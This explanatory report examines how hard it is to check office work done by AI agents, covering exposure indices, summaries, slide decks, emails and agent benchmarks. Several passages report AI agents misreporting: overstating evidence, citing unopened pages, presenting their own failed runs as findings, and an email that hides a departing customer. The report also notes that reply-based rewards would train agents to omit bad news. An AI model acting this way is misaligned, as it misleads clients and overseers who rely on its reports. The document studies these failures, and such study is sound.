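Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink use drafting correspondence as their example of a task whose score depends on the job. A legal secretary's letters are routine and follow templates, while a chief executive's are strategic and high-stakes.

How easy a letter is to check depends on how much of its value rests on facts a reviewer can look up. When a secretary writes to confirm a hearing, the court, the date, the case number and the client's address are all in the file, and once they match, little else can go wrong. When a chief executive writes to the staff about closing a factory, a reviewer can compare the closing date and the number of jobs with the board's decision just as quickly. The letter can pass every such check and still drive away engineers the company needs to keep. The personnel department can count the resignations afterwards, but it cannot know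 how many people would have left after a better letter.

How hard it is to check the task "prepare reports" also depends on the job. For a statistical assistant, it mostly means formatting tables of numbers. A chief sustainability officer has to weigh qualitative evidence and the views of interested parties, and there is no table to check the result against.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats novelty and verifiability as separate, so routine work is not always easy to check. It places boilerplate writing and standard reports among tasks with little novelty whose output a person must still review, and the human effort they need grows in proportion to the amount of work. A new algorithm with a good set of tests is novel but easier to verify, since an agent can use the tests to correct its own attempts. The paper's treatment of boilerplate partly conflicts with the high scores for template-based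 letters. A template settles the form of a letter, and a reviewer can check the blanks quickly. But a standard paragraph about appeal deadlines may be correct in general and wrong for a particular client, and only someone who knows the case will notice.

### Where two indices part

The best-known earlier measure of AI's effect on occupations comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues in an OpenAI-led team first released in 2023. As *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) explains, they counted a task as exposed if a language model of that time could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. In the most cited version, tasks that would also need additional software count for half.

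Across all 894 occupations, this measure has a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship) with the RL Feasibility Index. Much of the agreement comes from physical work. A language model cannot halve the time it takes to lay a floor, and a developer cannot teach floor-laying in a software environment, so both measures put floor layers near the bottom. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink kept only the tasks that pass the physical gate, the correlation fell to 0.38. With exposure labels from human annotators instead of GPT-4, the same restriction lowered the correlation from 0.85 to −0.10.

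Some of that drop is expected, because removing the most extreme cases from a sample tends to shrink a correlation. The size of the drop also depends on which tasks count as exposed. The correlation barely moves, from 0.58 to 0.55, if only tasks that a chatbot can speed up by itself count, but it falls from 0.89 to almost zero if tasks that need additional software count in full.

The kinds of jobs the two measures disagree on are more informative than the coefficient. Once physical tasks are excluded, research, engineering and writing jobs dominate the group with high exposure and low feasibility, which includes biochemists, physicists, medical scientists, editors and writers. A language model can save a writer hours on a first draft, but a developer has no quick and agreed way to score that draft. The older measure doesn't account for this difficulty. Its annotators saw only descriptions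 of tasks, so they had to assume that the results would be as good as before, and checking that is a large part of the job in writing and research.

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) says that scientists who hand work to agents do nearly as much thinking as before, now to inspect the work, because checking a literature summary against the original papers takes real time. It adds that a tired researcher may approve plausible output with little scrutiny. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) contrasts open-ended research with mathematical proofs. One can delegate a proof to anybody and check the result, but delegating open-ended research requires either somebody trustworthy or expensive, labour-intensive oversight.

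Rankings differ depending on the criteria used. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) scored about 19,000 O\*NET tasks on four criteria, including how much they depend on tacit knowledge and how plentiful the data are, and found the highest exposure in management, science and technology. Managers can therefore rank near the top of one AI index while chief executives rank near the bottom of another. Anyone using these rankings to decide what needs careful review should first find out what they measure.

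### How far to trust the index

AI models did the scoring, and models can differ widely in how they apply a rubric. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three leading models the dominant exposure rubric and identical tasks. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement was as low as 57%. The RL Feasibility Index is much more consistent across models. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the scoring with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, the three sets of occupation scores correlated at about 0.97. However, physical tasks inflate this agreement, as they do the agreement with the older measure, because all three models give most of them a zero. The levels are also less stable than the ranking. Payroll clerks scored 66 in the first version of the paper, which used an older Gemini model, and 75 in the revised one,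 so a gap of a few points between two jobs means little.

The index also measures how trainable a task is, which can differ from how easily a person can review the result. For example, a developer can take a thousand sound contracts, delete one clause from each, and score an agent on whether it finds the gap, because the developer knows what was deleted. A manager reviewing a new contract doesn't know what is missing, so the agent's work can be hard to check in use. With a late-paying dealer, a manager can easily check whether the dealer has settled, but it is hard for an agent to practice the conversation beforehand.

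No one has tested the index against actual automation, which Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink name as a next step. In the first version of their paper, they compared it with US job postings up to November 2025. Occupations one standard deviation higher on the index had about 3% fewer openings after the release of ChatGPT, relative to the rest, but the result was only marginally significant (p = 0.085), and vacancies can fall for many reasons. Whether firms automate a task also depends on wages, the law, and whether they perform the task often enough to repay the cost of building an environment for it. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* makes the same complaint about exposure scores in general, that nobody can know whether they are correct because there is no evidence yet to compare them with.

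### Fifteen common tasks

A manager usually has to decide about one piece of work, and an average over a whole occupation is too coarse for that. The table below runs from tasks that have a ready check to tasks that mostly lack one. The last column names a source for each claim that has one. Claims marked as reasoned, and the order of the rows, are inferences from how offices normally do the work.

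| Task | Check available | Cost of the check | When the truth appears | What stays unchecked | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice matching | Compare the invoice with the order and the delivery note | Seconds, by program | At once | Whether the company needed the goods | All reasoned |
| Data entry | Compare the record with the original form | Seconds per record | At once | Mistakes already on the form | High score: Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink; rest reasoned |
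| Bank reconciliation | Match ledger entries with the bank statement | Minutes | At once | Whether each payment was legitimate | An agent can finish it: Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño; rest reasoned |
| Payroll run | Compare pay with timesheets and the bank debit | Minutes | By payday, or when staff complain | Whether the timesheets are honest | High score: Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink; rest reasoned |
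| Proofreading | Compare the text with the manuscript and style guide | About a second reading | At once | Whether the text is true | High score: Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink; rest reasoned |
| Routine letter | Compare names, dates and amounts with the file | A minute or two | Within days | Whether the template suits the case | Routine and template-based: Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink; rest reasoned |
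| Tax return | Recalculate, and test against each filing rule | Minutes for the rules, hours for the records | At an audit, if there is one | Income the client never mentioned | High score: Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink; rule check: Cunningham; rest reasoned |
| Standard monthly report | Recalculate the figures and read the text | Grows with the amount of work | At once for figures, perhaps never for emphasis | Whether the report leaves out something unusual | Need for review and its growth: *The Novelty Bottleneck*; rest reasoned |
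| Budget spreadsheet | Fixed rules for answers, a judge for the rest | Seconds for the rules, hours for the assumptions | At the end of the year | Whether the assumptions were sensible | Division of checks: Poeltl and colleagues; rest reasoned |
| Contract review | A list of required clauses, then a second lawyer | Hours | In a dispute, so often never | A risk that nobody listed | All reasoned |
| Literature summary | Compare each claim with the original papers | Close to the cost of the work | As soon as someone reads the papers | Papers the author never found | Cost: *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*; rest reasoned |
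| Sales forecast | Compare with actual sales | Almost nothing, once sales are known | After the forecast period | Whether a good forecast was luck | All reasoned |
| Shortlist of applicants | Compare applications with the stated requirements | Minutes per application | Months later for those hired | How the rejected would have done | All reasoned |
| Product strategy | Expert opinion, then results | Days of senior staff time | Years later, if ever | What another strategy would have earned | A person must specify and verify: *The Novelty Bottleneck*; rest reasoned |
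| Performance review | Compare facts with records, and ask a second manager | An hour or more | Perhaps never | Whether the rating is fair | All reasoned |

Even invoice matching can miss fraud, because the invoice, the order and the delivery note will all agree if a dishonest employee placed the order. Companies usually guard against this by having someone else approve orders, so the invoice check depends on that person's earlier judgement. An agent that takes over both the ordering and the matching removes that protection, although each task looks as easy to check as before.

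A check can also be cheap but possible only after a long wait. Comparing a forecast with actual sales takes a minute and is one of the cheapest checks in the table, but it comes too late for anyone who has to set next year's production now. Catalini and colleagues count this wait as part of the cost of verification. A firm can check a literature summary sooner by paying more people to read, but this doesn't shorten the wait for sales figures.

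Shortlists are harder to learn from than forecasts because the employer sees outcomes only for the people it hires. An employer who hires five of two hundred applicants finds out within a year how those five perform, but has no record of the mistake if the agent wrongly rejected the best candidate. An employer who judges the agent by its successful hires could trust it for years while it screens out, say, everyone with a gap in their employment history. To find the pattern, the employer would have to read a sample of the rejected applications, and would still have only a reader's opinion of how those people might have done.

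Performance ratings are hard to check because a rating can change the outcome that is supposed to test it. If an agent reports that an employee missed three deadlines, a manager can confirm that from the project records. But suppose the agent also rates the employee as below average, and because of that rating the employee gets duller projects and less help, and has a poor second year. The poor results will appear to confirm the rating, whether or not it was fair.

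## Summaries, slide decks and emails: what can be tested in each

An agent's findings usually reach a manager or a client as a summary, a slide deck or an email. Each contains figures that a program can check and choices that only someone who knows the reader can judge. The invented consultancy's package has a summary, a deck and an email, and all three leave out the note on page 31 about the departing customer. The table gives examples of what different checkers can test in them.

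| Who can test it | Two-page summary | Ten-slide deck | Email to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program | Whether totals match the accounts and quotations match the export word for word | Whether chart figures match the sales table and all text fits on its slide | Whether the address is in the client's file and the attachment is there |
| An AI model | Whether the export supports each claim | Whether each slide's title fits its chart | Which promises the email makes |
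| An informed reader | Whether the most important news comes first | Whether the deck makes the right point for this meeting | Whether the firm can keep the promises, and whether the tone suits this client |
| Nobody at delivery | Whether sales will grow by 5% | Whether moving two salespeople will pay off | Whether the email will help to keep the client |

### Testing a summary claim by claim

A common way to check a summary automatically is to split it into single claims and compare each one with the source. Suppose the summary contains the sentence "Sales rose 6% to $4.77 million, the western region grew fastest, and late delivery was the most common complaint." A model splits this into four claims: the total, the growth rate, the fastest-growing region and the most common complaint. The checker then searches the source for passages relevant to each claim. A model decides whether those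 passages support the claim, or a program does if the claim is a plain figure.

Models are good at splitting a text into separate claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 longer answers. The model had misstated one claim and missed three others. Another 13 of the extracted claims were accurate but needed the surrounding text to make sense, as can happen when a claim begins with "it" or "she".

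Evidence is harder to find for a claim about all the notes in the export than for a claim about one. For example, no single note shows that late delivery was the most common complaint. A checker that pulls up the five best-matching notes will find five complaints about late delivery and may pass the claim, even if complaints about broken parts are more common. Testing the claim properly requires a model to label every note by type of complaint and a program to count the labels.

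The final decision depends on how strict the instructions are. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) used a prompt with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that allows only two answers, supported and not supported. A claim fails if the evidence lacks any important part of it. It also fails if it gets a number, date or name wrong, is too broad, or adds a cause that the evidence doesn't give. The model must use only the evidence, not information from elsewhere.

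Checking a summary only against its source can count against good writing. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, point out that human writers often add background on purpose, which such a checker treats as made up. On one of their five datasets, a set of science news, human summaries scored below the average of five AI models when the checker used the source alone. The human scores recovered once the checker could consult outside knowledge. If the consultancy's summary mentioned that the spring had been unusually wet, a strict checker would flag the remark, and a manager would have to decide whether it was helpful context or a guess.

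### How often summaries go wrong

Published error rates for summaries run from zero to above 90%, largely because studies count different things. At the low end, two annotators for *SciZoom* (2026) checked 223 AI-written statements of scientific papers' contributions against the papers. They found 91.7% fully supported, the rest partly supported and none unsupported. Papers tend to list their contributions outright, so this is an easy kind of summary.

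Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting AI errors, had models summarise more than 7,700 articles in late 2025 and scored the results with its own detector. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had unfaithful content in 3.3% of its summaries. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was 13.6%. Rates were higher for long and technical articles, which suggests that summaries of a 40-page export would be less reliable. Newer versions of all these models have since come out, and the detector's errors may account for some of the differences between them.

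Vectara's figures apply to whole summaries and *SciZoom*'s to single statements, which makes a large difference. If 2% of claims are wrong and errors occur at random, a summary with 30 claims has a 45% chance of containing at least one error.

Finished commercial products can have high error rates. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 medical notes that three AI scribes had drafted from doctors' consultations, and found at least one confirmed failure in 31.3% of the notes. The first search for errors flagged 5,898 suspected faults, but a panel confirmed only 618, so an office that relied on that search alone would have spent most of its time on false alarms.

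For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 broadcasters graded 2,709 answers by the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 30 questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). The assistants had to find their own sources, so these rates probably overstate the errors an agent would make in summarising a document it already has. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% between sets of answers, probably in part because some journalists graded more strictly than others. In the BBC's set, the share fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

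Summaries seem to overstate the evidence more often than they invent facts. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It counted a conclusion as broader if it dropped a quantity, so that "60% of the patients improved" became "patients improve", moved from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. With ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3, the share of texts with such a conclusion was 26 to 73 percentage points higher among the summaries than among the originals. Asking for accuracy often widened this gap. ChatGPT-4o's rose from 45 to 60 points, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4.

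A change of tense is a mild fault, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a broader statement is sometimes justified. But the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in experts' summaries of the same articles.

Current models still overstate their evidence. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined the main conclusions of research reports by seven AI systems. For each conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for support and another for anything that limited or contradicted it. A model then scored how far the conclusion went beyond the combined evidence, from 1 to 5, with 3 or more meaning it went materially too far. About a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 45% to 54% of Claude Opus 5.5's, depending on the set of questions,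 and 85% to 93% of Gemini Deep Research's.

An ordinary claim test doesn't include a search for contrary evidence. The consultancy's summary could say that dealers like the new mower and cite three who do, while eleven others complain about its battery. The claim would pass because the export contains support for it. The agent may not have looked at the other notes. GPT-5.6 Luna, another of the seven systems, opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

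A second model used as a checker may also be too lenient about such claims. According to *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated sweeping scientific statements more highly than laypeople or experts did. If the agent and its checker share that tendency, the checker will approve claims that a specialist would send back.

Readers cannot rely on a good impression either, because a manager who skims a summary will notice how well it reads long before noticing how much it contains. Liu and colleagues had people rank a human-written summary against summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models, without knowing which was which. The human summary beat each model in 66% to 90% of the comparisons. It scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on coherence.

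### Omissions and emphasis

A claim test checks only the claims in a summary, so it can't detect a fact that the summary leaves out. An omission can also change the meaning of what remains. In one of the EBU's examples, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. Both numbers come from the source, but the scientists had enough information to investigate only 29 of the events in detail. Climate change had therefore intensified 86% of the events they investigated, while a reader of the answer would have inferred 11%.

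Asking a model whether anything is missing may be a weak check. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on medical notes. They took notes they had checked against transcripts of the consultations and made a flawed copy of each by removing, adding or altering one fact. AI judges then assessed both versions. Eight designs of judge preferred the sound version in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one had been removed. Ties counted as half, and choosing at random would score 50%.

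In practice a judge sees only one version of a note, and under that condition none of the eight designs could usefully tell notes with omissions from complete ones. Fox and colleagues suggest that this is because the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to look up. They got better results by having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The most sensitive version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. It was worst at finding omissions when the note still mentioned the fact elsewhere, for example when a finding was missing from the examination section but the conclusion still relied on it.

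Listing the facts works less well for a sales export, because a two-page summary should leave nearly all of them out. The checker has to know which facts are important, and models agree only slightly on that without written criteria. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same details, the models' agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a separate run with written criteria, two graders reached 0.66. The consultancy's rule about any lost customer worth more than a tenth of sales is such a criterion.

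A checker can also learn what is important from past work. In *OmitEHR*, Lin and Welch (2026) trained a model on summaries that clinicians wrote before AI tools became common, to predict which sentences of a patient's record a clinician would include. The model then lists the sentences that seem important but are missing from an AI-written summary. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs at most 13 cents per summary. A hospital has thousands of old summaries to learn from, but a consultancy may have only a few dozen, all for different clients. The method is also likely to work best on facts that writers include routinely, so it may miss an unusual one, such as the loss of a company's largest customer.

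*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests a method that needs no list. The method changes one fact in the source, for example by making page 31 say that the customer *would* renew, and measures how much this alters the probability that a model assigns to the unchanged summary. If the probability hardly changes, the summary probably doesn't contain the fact. However, rewording the source without changing its facts also alters the probability. Correcting for this lowered the method's score for telling complete meeting summaries from incomplete ones to between 0.59 and 0.62, where guessing scores 0.5.

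None of these methods tests emphasis. If the agent mentioned the departing customer in the last line of page two, the summary would pass both the claim test and the omission test, but a busy client might never reach that line. Liu and colleagues found that models follow the order of the source more closely than human writers do, so a fact from page 31 of 40 is likely to appear near the end of the summary.

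A model can at least detect when a summary is more positive or negative than its source. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries by older models such as GPT-3.5 changed the framing of the source in roughly 15% to 35% of cases. But matching the source isn't always right. The client's sales staff typed the notes in the export, and they may have had reasons to play down complaints about late delivery. Someone who knows the staff has to decide whether the summary should correct for that.

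### Slide decks

Much of a deck's accuracy is easy to test because charts in presentation files usually contain their data. A program can compare every bar in a chart with the source table, such as sales by region. If the agent pastes charts in as pictures, a model has to read the numbers off the image, which is slower and less certain, so it helps to ask for editable charts.

The errors a program can find in the slides depend on which document it compares them with. Suppose one slide repeats the summary's forecast that sales will grow 5%, to $5.01 million. The slide would pass a check against the summary. But without the departing customer's $600,000, this year's sales would have been $4.17 million, so the remaining customers would have to buy 20% more to reach the forecast. Nobody can prove the forecast wrong on the day of the meeting, but a reader who knows about page 31 has good reason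 to doubt it. Checking the three documents against one another would not reveal the problem, because they all leave out the departing customer.

Layout needs its own test, since a slide file can be valid and still look wrong on the screen. A long title may run into the chart below it, or a label may fall off the edge. A program can turn each slide into an image and check it for overlaps and cut-off text. *ReDeck* (2026) makes this part of the writing process, so that an agent repairs its slides based on how they look.

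Correct figures and a clean layout can still mislead. If a bar chart of the client's total sales starts at $4.4 million instead of zero, this year's bar is 3.7 times as tall as last year's, although sales grew by 6%. A program can check where the axis starts once someone has thought of this problem.

Researchers have broken much of the remaining quality of a deck into things that can be counted. For decks about scientific papers, *SlideLab* (2026) counts unsupported claims, illegible or made-up figures, and ordering faults, such as results that come before the method. It also measures the fraction of the paper's key points that the deck covers. A sales export has no author who has already chosen its key points, so someone at the consultancy would have to list them before a checker could measure coverage.

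Automatic scores agree with people quite well on single slides. For *InfoVis* (2026), pairs of experts ranked slides that five systems made from the same instructions, and GPT-4.1 scored them too. On slides made from a text description, the model and the experts agreed on which of two slides was better 91% of the time, excluding ties. *ReDeck* compared an automatic judge with the majority view of three annotators on four aspects of a deck. Agreement was lowest for aesthetics, at 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, based on only ten items.

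Agreement can be much weaker for a deck as a whole. In *PresentBench* (2026), people and a model ranked the same five decks by overall quality, and the average correlation between their rankings was 0.26. A detailed rubric brought the automatic scores closer to the human ones. But the people's own rankings had a correlation of only 0.66 with one another, which *PresentBench* treats as the most an automatic score can be expected to reach.

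Some of that disagreement is about taste, and some probably arises because the raters had no meeting to prepare for. Whether a deck makes the right point depends on what the audience has to decide. The departing customer belongs on the first slide if the client's board is deciding whether to lease a second warehouse, but hardly matters if the meeting is about this year's sales bonuses. Nothing in the export shows which meeting the deck is for. The partner can put the decision in the agent's instructions, and a model can then check whether each slide bears on it. But the partner still has to know what will sway this board.

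### Emails

An email is short, so its facts take little time to check. The recipient should be checked more carefully, because the sender can correct a summary later but usually can't take back an email. A program can confirm that the address is in the client's file, but that check won't stop a recommendation to move two of the sales staff from going too early to the client's sales manager, whose address is also in the file.

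Commitments are hard to test claim by claim because the source doesn't contain them. Suppose the agent writes, "We will send a revised forecast by Friday at no extra cost." Nothing in the export supports or contradicts this, and it becomes true only if the consultancy does the work. A model can list such promises for approval, but the partner has to decide whether anyone is free to do the work in time and whether the contract covers it. Some promises are also hard to spot. For example, "As always, we'll look after the dealers" might commit the firm to repeating a negotiation it once handled as a favour.

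Programs can partly measure tone by counting emotional words. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) did this with essays before and after revision. Human revisions hardly changed the emotional content, but AI revisions increased positive language by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%. In one essay about self-driving cars, the model removed the drawbacks. A partner who asks an agent to polish a blunt warning may therefore get back a warmer message without the warning. Counting emotional words can show that the tone has changed, but someone who knows the client has to judge whether the change is an improvement.

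Readers' reactions to AI-written messages depend heavily on what they know about how the sender wrote them. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) reviews an earlier email study in which people trusted writers less when told that AI had been involved, though what people said about AI didn't always match how they reacted. In a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, readers trusted Airbnb hosts less when their profiles were labeled as written with an AI tool, even though people had written all the profiles.

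Without a label, the effect may disappear. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), which also describes the Airbnb experiment, found that AI changes to real posts had no effect on trust. Readers could barely tell which posts AI had changed, and when unsure, they assumed a person was the author. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), participants judged the sender of an email after being told different things about how the sender had written it. The paper concludes that people form overly positive impressions of senders, even though AI writing tools are now widespread.

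Most of this evidence concerns strangers judging one another, and a client of ten years may react differently. But it suggests that a recipient's reaction is a poor measure of the text alone. A client could be pleased with an email, then annoyed by it after a colleague mentions that an agent wrote it.

Replies and sales are real outcomes that a program can count, but they work best as ground truth for mass mailings, where a company can send two versions to randomly chosen customers and compare the results. If 5% of recipients answer one version and 6% answer the other, the company needs to send about 8,000 emails of each to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. The consultancy writes to this client only a few dozen times a year, too few for such a test.

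Counting replies also rewards misleading and unclear emails. An invented deadline ("this offer ends tonight") gets more answers than an honest description, and so does a vague email that forces the recipient to ask what it means. Sales figures have a similar weakness, because an agent can win an order by promising a delivery date that the factory can't meet, and the sale is recorded weeks before the complaint. A company can reduce the problem by also counting cancellations and complaints, but it then has to wait longer for the results.

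In the consultancy's case, the agent's email reports growth of 6% and doesn't mention the departing customer. The client's managing director, who hasn't heard the news from the sales staff, writes back within minutes to say that the board will be pleased. An honest email would have led to a difficult phone call. If a developer used replies like this as the training reward, the agent would learn to leave out bad news.

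## Do agents do worse on work that is hard to check?

If developers can train a model well only on work they can score, agents should do better on the consultancy's sales table than on its summary, even if both take a person equally long. Nobody has tested this prediction directly, but several groups have graded agents on realistic office tasks, and their scores partly support it. The scores also depend heavily on who graded the work and which tasks the researchers included.

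### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested agents on its own staff's work. In a first, small test in February 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over three of his tasks (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026). The agents failed at all three. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article that still had so many small errors after about forty comments that Ho preferred to start again. Claude Code built a working web page for an economic model, but many of the page's predictions were far from those of the original. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text of a finished article to a newsletter platform but made up the footnotes.

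Only the first of these tasks is hard to check. Anyone can compare footnotes with the original document, or one set of predictions with another.

Epoch then built a larger test, the Epoch Automation Reports, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about the same context as a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

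Epoch graded the agents' work against a rubric of what it expects from employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would hand over a task to an agent only at 100%, and no task reached that standard. If an employee had submitted any of the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

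A score of 65% is further from acceptable work than it sounds. If a task has 20 criteria and an agent meets each of them 65% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. At 95% per criterion, it would meet all 20 only 36% of the time. Real criteria are not independent, but results on another benchmark, AA-Briefcase, follow a similar pattern. It gives agents long projects built from thousands of emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

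The agents in Epoch's test did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's graphics to learn from but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer given the same task drew a simple one. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

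Agents met the standard on one task, making a basic chart, and Epoch removed it from the test. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A basic chart is also among the easiest things on the list to check, because a person can compare it with the data in a minute. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that agents have mastered, open-ended work will make up a growing share of the test, and the average score will understate how much agents can do.

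*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November. None of the six met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra rank highest on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

Of these tests, Epoch's supports the prediction most clearly, but it covers only 11 tasks at one organisation. "Open-ended" also doesn't mean quite the same as "hard to check". Designing an experiment is open-ended, but anyone who opened the results could have spotted GPT-6 Astra's mistake, because a fifth of the runs were empty.

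### Banking, law and consulting

APEX-Agents seems to show the opposite. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to build training and test material for AI developers, made this benchmark with investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Its 480 tasks take an expert about two hours each. The agent works in a deliberately messy file system, with duplicate files and half-finished projects for other clients.

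In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 24% of the tasks right on the first try, and GPT-5.2 got 23% (BusinessGhana, *Are AI agents ready for the workplace*). A month later Claude Opus 4.6 led with 30% (Brand and Burnham, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, 2026). By September Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 75.5% (Mercor, *APEX Benchmarks*). The top score tripled in eight months, even though law and consulting depend on judgement as much as any office work. This suggests that the difficulty of checking the work did little to hold agents back.

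Part of the rise may come from a change in the benchmark, since the September scores are for version 1.1 and the January and February scores are for the original. Brand and Burnham had suspected that the original set-up held models back, because the agent had to manage 79 tools, many of them thin wrappers around software the models could already use. On version 1.1 alone, Opus 5.5 scored about eight points more than the older Opus 5, but the margins of error overlap.

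The content of the tasks matters more. About 90% of them require a written answer, which an AI judge compares with a list of self-contained facts. One task is to decide whether the data exposed in a breach count as personal data under the EU's privacy law. Another is to calculate the present value of payments to shareholders if a company becomes a property investment trust. Both have answers that can be checked, but a letter advising the client how to respond to the breach would be much harder to grade. The rapid improvement was therefore mostly in the checkable part of professions known for work that is hard to check.

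Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% on Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark, which includes law and consulting, compared with 67.6% on its software engineering benchmark and 61.8% on its accounting benchmark. If checkability alone determined scores, software and accounting should have come out ahead. But the experts who wrote APEX-Agents used AI models to help make its tasks harder, so a score there partly reflects how difficult they chose to make it. The same is probably true of most benchmarks, so the order of these scores is weak evidence either way.

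Familiarity with the tasks can also raise a score. Mercor wrote new tasks to extend GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, and five leading models scored 13 to 27 points lower on the new tasks than on the public ones. The new tasks may be harder, or developers may have trained on material close to the public set. All 480 original APEX-Agents tasks were also public by February.

### Freelance projects and workers' ratings

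Agents do far worse on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that clients commissioned from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include product animations, floor plans, music, data analysis and web applications, and took the freelancers 29 hours on average. Human evaluators compare each agent's version with the freelancer's. The main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

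The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest results, with Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects, Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report. Better software explains some of the improvement since 2025. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised each draft until it judged the work satisfactory or the budget ran out.

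A low score here doesn't show that agents fail because work is hard to check, since clients can see or hear most of what they receive. Brand and Burnham attribute the early results partly to the length of the projects and to models' general weakness with images, sound and video. They also note that the test computers could not run common design programs such as Photoshop.

The few successes at launch fit the prediction less well. According to Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, they were mostly sound effects, logos and similar creative work, along with some reports. Agents failed at complex editing and at briefs with many precise steps. A precise brief is easier to check than a logo because a reviewer can go through it line by line, but it also gives the agent more ways to fail. Only a few versions of a floor plan match the measurements, while many different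 logos could satisfy a client. Six projects (2.5%) are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a task can be easier to pass when it has no single right answer.

The most favourable evidence on agents' open-ended work comes from workers' ratings. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, wrote up to two concrete examples of each, and had language models answer them in text. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them. A 7 means the manager could use the answer without edits, and a 9 means it is better than an average worker's. Across 41 models, 60% of the answers scored at least 7 and 27% scored 9. For tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the share of leading models' answers scoring at least 7 rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over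 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

Success varied less between fields than the prediction might suggest. It ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the researchers included only tasks with a substantial written part. But a field's average can hide a large gap between its easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks. The raters also had to check the work themselves, and one who didn't know what was on page 31 of the original document might well give a smooth two-page summary an 8.

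The four tests use such different standards that their scores cannot be lined up.

| Test | Who grades | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch, with a rubric | Work that Epoch would accept from an employee | 65% of criteria met, no task accepted (October 2026) |
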